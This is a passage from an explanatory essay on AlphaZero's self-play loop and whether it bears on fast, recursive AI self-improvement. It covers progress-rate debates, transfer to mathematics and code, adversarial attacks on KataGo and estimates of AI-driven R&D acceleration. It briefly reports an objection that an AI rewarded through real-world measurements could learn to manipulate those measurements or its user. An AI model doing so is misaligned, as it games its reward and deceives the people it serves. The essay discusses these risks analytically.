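Chess has the best historical record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated engines for decades, and Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses its lists for a series starting in 1985. AI Impacts found one clear jump in these ratings, in 2007, worth a bit over five years of progress. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* instead dates the jump to 2008, puts it at four years, and reports no jump worth more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. In both accounts, the biggest jump came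 from conventional engines, about a decade before AlphaZero.

During the 2021 conversation, Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he thought the chess graph looked like. Yudkowsky guessed that it rose a little for Deep Blue, levelled off, and jumped again for DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. The Swedish lists can't be used to check his guess directly because they include neither Deep Blue, which was a one-off machine, nor AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released.

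According to the Stockfish team, the engine gained about 150 Elo points between the late 2016 version that lost to AlphaZero and version 11 in early 2020. That is about 50 points a year, so AlphaZero's lead in the 1,000-game match roughly equaled one year of Stockfish's progress. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Stockfish's gains against its own older versions probably overstate its progress, but it is unlikely to be near ten years. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, which implies a lead of at least 400 points. Converting that lead into years would require a record of shogi ratings like the Swedish one for chess.

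Using nearly the same method, DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the trend in Go and about one year ahead in chess. Christiano's explanation is that very little money or effort had gone into Go programs before DeepMind. One of the best, Zen, was mostly the work of a single programmer. He described "pull an AlphaGo" as what happens when a large laboratory takes over a problem from people like that. Many developers had competed in chess for decades, leaving much less for a newcomer to find. Other explanations are possible, since Go suits convolutional networks better and chess engines may be closer to perfect play. With only three games, it is hard to separate these causes.

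### Innovations and industries

Yudkowsky summed up the disagreement as whether AGI, an AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work, will be more like an innovation or like a measure of performance across a whole industry. Christiano accepted the description. He thought innovations start small and have little effect at first, and that by the time a technology matters, many people are spending heavily on it and have already made the easy improvements. He thought deep learning was already behaving like a young industry, with fewer surprises each year. He expected anyone hoping to leap ahead with AGI to be competing with companies that had invested trillions of dollars.

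The strongest counterexample to gradual progress is the atomic bomb, though Yudkowsky thought the Wright brothers' first aeroplane would serve just as well. He remarked that a suitable graph could make even nuclear weapons look like business as usual. Christiano answered that the bomb came closer to a sudden leap than almost any other technology, but that it took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. The aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and by then it was turning into an industry. Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to improve itself without waiting for an industry to grow around it. If he is right, neither the evidence from ordinary industries nor most of the evidence from Go applies.

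Christiano also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. A sudden increase in spending can make a whole field advance abruptly, as DeepMind's investment did in Go.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), DeepMind's own safety researchers side with the gradualists and judge large jumps in AI ability unlikely. The argument for jumps they find most compelling is that some methods only start to work past a threshold. For example, getting a language model to reason step by step helps only once the model is large enough. But many technologies have thresholds and sudden jumps are still rare, so the researchers expect crossing one to make little difference. Their conclusion isn't independent support for AI Impacts or Christiano's essay, because it draws on both.

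### Is the world enough like a game?

Yudkowsky used the example again in 2022, this time naming AlphaZero, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons why AGI is likely to be deadly. He writes in the first item that AlphaZero "blew past all accumulated human knowledge about Go" after about a day of self-play, which is roughly how long it needed to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. He concludes that neither human ability nor human learning speed will limit AGI.

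The part about ability is well supported. Some people had expected AI to stall at about human level once it had nobody left to learn from, but in Go it didn't. The part about learning speed is only partly supported. Yudkowsky also argues that minds much smarter than ours could learn from less evidence than we need, but AlphaZero learned from millions of games of Go, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. It learned quickly because a computer can generate Go games very quickly, and in most other areas evidence comes more slowly.

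Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in his 2017 post. He suggested that Hanson's side might fall back on the claim that the real world contains many facts that are slow to learn, however fast an AI thinks. He found this implausible because people learn such facts from one another within a lifetime, and he asked his opponents to state the claim openly so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

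The same question came up in 2025, when the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a small group with a new kind of AI could reach superintelligence with almost no warning and few resources. A reader objected that AlphaZero is a poor model for this because a chess program needs only the rules, whereas progress in most fields may be limited by how fast a system can collect good data. Byrnes answered with two other scenarios of rapid learning. In one, an AI spends 24 hours reading about cryptocurrency and trying out the code, and ends up understanding it better than any human expert. In the other, an AI does the work of the entire human research enterprise and runs hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments at once.

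The cryptocurrency example is more convincing, because people have already written down most of what the AI would need and it can test code on a computer. The objection is stronger against the second example, because an AI that runs hundreds of thousands of experiments needs laboratories, equipment and people. The reader asked whether the rest of us wouldn't notice it acquiring them. Another reader, applying Christiano's argument, said that if a superintelligence can ever be trained on a single gaming computer, more than a year earlier somebody with a much larger cluster will probably have trained a system that can automate big parts of AI research.

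## Is self-play a form of recursive self-improvement, and does it work outside games?

AlphaZero's network got much better at chess through self-play, but its learning algorithm stayed exactly as DeepMind had written it. Recursive self-improvement usually means that the AI improves the algorithm too, so that each advance helps to produce the next. AlphaZero's training loop does work outside games, above all in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. AI research done by AI only partly meets the conditions the loop needs.

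### Amplify, then distil

Within days of the AlphaGo Zero paper, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) described the system's training as two alternating steps. In the first, which Christiano calls amplification, the search improves on the network's choices. In the second, now known as distillation, the network learns to imitate the search, whose choices keep changing as the network improves.

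Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber had published the same idea a few months earlier under the name expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). In their version, the search is a slow expert and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it. Their program started from random play at Hex and eventually beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program.

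The gains stop when the search no longer corrects the network. In a position with one clearly best move, the search gives that move a larger share of simulations than the network's probability for it, and training then raises that probability. This repeats until the network puts nearly all its probability on the move. Mathematicians call this a fixed point because repeating the procedure changes nothing.

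AlphaGo Zero's network seems to have levelled off well before that. The finished program was about 2,100 Elo points stronger with search than without it, so the search was still correcting many of the network's moves. Presumably the network was too small to learn those corrections. Only AlphaZero's programmers could respond to such a limit by designing a larger network or a more efficient search.

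### Does that count as recursive self-improvement?

Whether self-play counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a broad one that includes AI improving through data it has produced itself. They compare this to human culture, in which each generation learns from what the last one wrote down. AI that redesigns its own code or chips is closer to genetic evolution. AlphaZero learned from its own games but did not redesign its code or chips.

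Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement much more narrowly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says AI has not reached this point.

There are cases in between. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, including AlphaZero's lead author David Silver, had a program search for its own learning rule by testing candidates on many agents in many environments. They report in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) that the resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on Atari video games. Here AI did improve the learning algorithm, though people designed the search procedure.

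What each loop can lead to matters more than whether it counts as recursive self-improvement. If people choose the algorithm and the AI can't change it, the loop can improve the AI only as far as that algorithm allows. An AI that can change the algorithm might move that limit. In his 2021 discussions with Yudkowsky, Christiano conceded that AI improving AI would go extremely fast if it were like AlphaZero, so the dispute is about how much AI research resembles a board game.

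### What the loop needs

AlphaZero could play 44 million training games because a computer can apply the rules of chess exactly and with very little computation. The clear result of each game was just as important. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that somebody wins a game of Go even if both players move at random, so training gets useful information from the start. The search also has to beat the raw network reliably, or the network would have nothing better to imitate.

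Games also provide an opponent of the right strength. A beginner learns little from losing every game to a champion. In self-play, both sides improve together, so the games never become hopeless or trivial. Most problems outside games have no opponent, so researchers have to find another source of suitably difficult tasks.

### From games to proofs and programs

*Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which reduced the need for an exact simulator. MuZero learns to summarise a position, predict how the summary changes after each move, and estimate a policy and value from the summary. It searches ahead using this learned model instead of the game's rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a record across 57 Atari games, for which AlphaZero's method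 had been unsuitable.

However, MuZero still learned from real games that a computer could run quickly. Its main Atari results used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. MuZero shows that a program can look ahead without using the rules, but not that the method works where experience is slow or expensive to collect.

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, applied the loop to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This turns proving a theorem into a one-player game in which each step of the proof is a move. Lean serves as an exact simulator, computing what remains to be proved after each move. The game ends when nothing remains, so the result is also exact.

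Mathematics has no opponent, so DeepMind needed a very large supply of problems to train AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes how a language model turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. For the hardest competition problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of each problem and trained on those before returning to the original.

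At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days, whereas contestants get nine hours in total. AI has since moved far beyond olympiad mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list examples from 2026, including a proposed proof, written in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups.

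Language models can also learn from verifiable rewards without tree search. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, on questions with checkable answers. The model wrote several answers to each question, a program marked them, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

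DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search but gave up on it, because a sentence can continue in far more ways than a chess game and the company could not train a value estimate good enough to guide the search. Instead, it had the model attempt each problem repeatedly. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁶). This is useful only if something can identify the correct attempt, so outside games the search often depends on a reliable checker.

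This kind of training also works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on verifiable rewards solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had hundreds. The training seemed to make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. But an Nvidia team soon reported in *ProRL* (2025) that, after longer training on more varied tasks, a model solved problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts. So the limit that Yue and colleagues found may reflect how little training the models had.

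*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to self-play, because one language model both invents small programming puzzles and solves them. Solving a puzzle means predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter checks both the puzzles and the answers. The model gets no reward for inventing a puzzle it always or never solves, and the largest reward for one it solves only occasionally. This encourages puzzles that are difficult but solvable, much as self-play in games provides an evenly matched opponent.

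Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on coding and mathematics tests by about 10 percentage points, to 50.4%. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had learned from problems people had collected. The gain in mathematics was about 15 points, even though all the training puzzles were about code. The "zero" in the name could mislead, because this model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code, while AlphaZero's network started from random parameters.

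### The case for wider transfer

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that AlphaGo Zero's loop might work for general reasoning. Language models give better answers when they use more computing to think, so a company could let a model think at length, train the next model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat. If this worked, Ord argued, it would matter to governments because much of the improvement could happen inside a company before it released anything.

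One objection is that models trained on their own output can get worse. Genewein and colleagues accept this for naive retraining, but they point out that AlphaZero's network learned from the results of a search rather than from its own first guesses. If extra thinking improves a language model's answers, those answers can be useful training data. With millions of people using such models, companies could collect many of these improved answers.

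In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people can't take AI much beyond what people know, and that high-quality human data is running out. They say future systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions over months or years. Their example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more.

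For everyday goals, "Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests rewards based on measurements in the world. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results, while the user's feedback adjusts which measurements count. These measurements would serve the same purpose as the result of a game, but much less reliably. AlphaZero could get the reward for a win in chess only by winning, but Steven Byrnes objected that a capable AI rewarded through such measurements could learn to manipulate them or the user.

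Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that is trying to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning from experience. Founding the company shows his confidence in the approach, but the argument for it still needs results outside simulations and checkable problems.

### What self-play can miss

Even in Go, where the loop works best, self-play left large weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program only to exploit KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacking program was so weak at Go in general that amateurs could beat it easily.

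Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo's evaluation of the position seemed not to reflect the danger until it was too late for the ring to escape. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without help from a computer. The strategy also worked against other Go programs trained by self-play.

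A follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024), tested three defences. All three helped against the original attack, but none stopped newly trained attackers. KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training, and a new attacker still won 91% of games. The attacker's win rate was 81% when KataGo was trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% when a different design replaced its convolutional network.

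The rules gave KataGo the correct result of every training game, so the weakness came from which games it played. Neither side in self-play had much incentive to build these strange rings, so the network learned little about them. Evidently, a very high average level of play doesn't rule out simple ways to lose. That is mostly a curiosity in a Go program, but it would matter more in an AI that people rely on in an adversarial setting.

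Outside games, there may be no clear rules for judging whether an AI has succeeded. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem: nobody knows how to produce fast, reliable feedback on general intelligence, particularly once AI is better than the people judging it. They think this is one of the most plausible reasons recursive self-improvement might stall. Physical experiments are also slow, even if an AI can think of them quickly.

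### How AI research compares with self-play

Parts of AI research fit AlphaZero's loop well. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, the company's main language model, and shortened that training by about 1%. Candidate programs were easy to test, and their running time gave a clear measure of success. Because AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, this was a case of AI slightly speeding up its own development.

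The most thorough study of the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

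The figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

The estimate is limited to "well-defined tasks." As Lorica notes, much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to more complex work.

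AI cannot yet reliably judge research that, unlike a game, has no score. *TASTE*, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the labels on its 92 pairs 77% of the time. The best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

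Even the experts' ratings are unreliable here. Before the experts discussed them, they agreed with one another barely more often than chance. In a discussion of the benchmark, one co-author distinguished research taste that is easy to verify from taste that is hard to verify, and doubted that training on one hard-to-verify test would carry over to others. The co-author thought models would already be much stronger if this were easy.

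AI research also differs from self-play in how much time and compute each attempt takes. AlphaZero updated its chess network 700,000 times in nine hours, or more than 20 times a second. Small AI experiments can be quick, but finding out whether an idea helps a leading model may take a large training run. Choosing experiments well reduces the number of these runs, but each one still takes a lot of compute.

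More thinking seems to help, as search helped AlphaZero. In *TASTE*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. AI research therefore has a clear result for many tasks and some benefit from extra thinking, but only a partial substitute for an exact simulator that takes little compute to run.

A doubled pace of research is also not necessarily recursive. If better tools doubled the pace once and then had no further effect, progress would be faster but wouldn't keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that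 Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

Whether self-improvement compounds depends on how much further progress each improvement produces. Suppose each improvement leads to another one half as large. The total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so feedback only doubles the original gain. If each improvement leads to a larger one, the total would grow without limit unless something else slowed it, such as a shortage of chips or harder research problems.

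*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explores this with a more detailed model. In it, going from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, about 53 years with weak feedback, and less than half a year with very strong feedback. The inputs are illustrative, so these numbers aren't forecasts, but they show how much the timeline depends on the strength of the feedback. We can't infer that strength from METR's estimate of the current pace.

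In the DeepMind Institute's November 2026 essay *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein treats recursive self-improvement as one of four routes to superintelligence. The others are larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination among many AI agents. AlphaZero's loop could help supply the data for larger models even if AI never takes over the design of its successors, because better answers from one model can be used to train the next.
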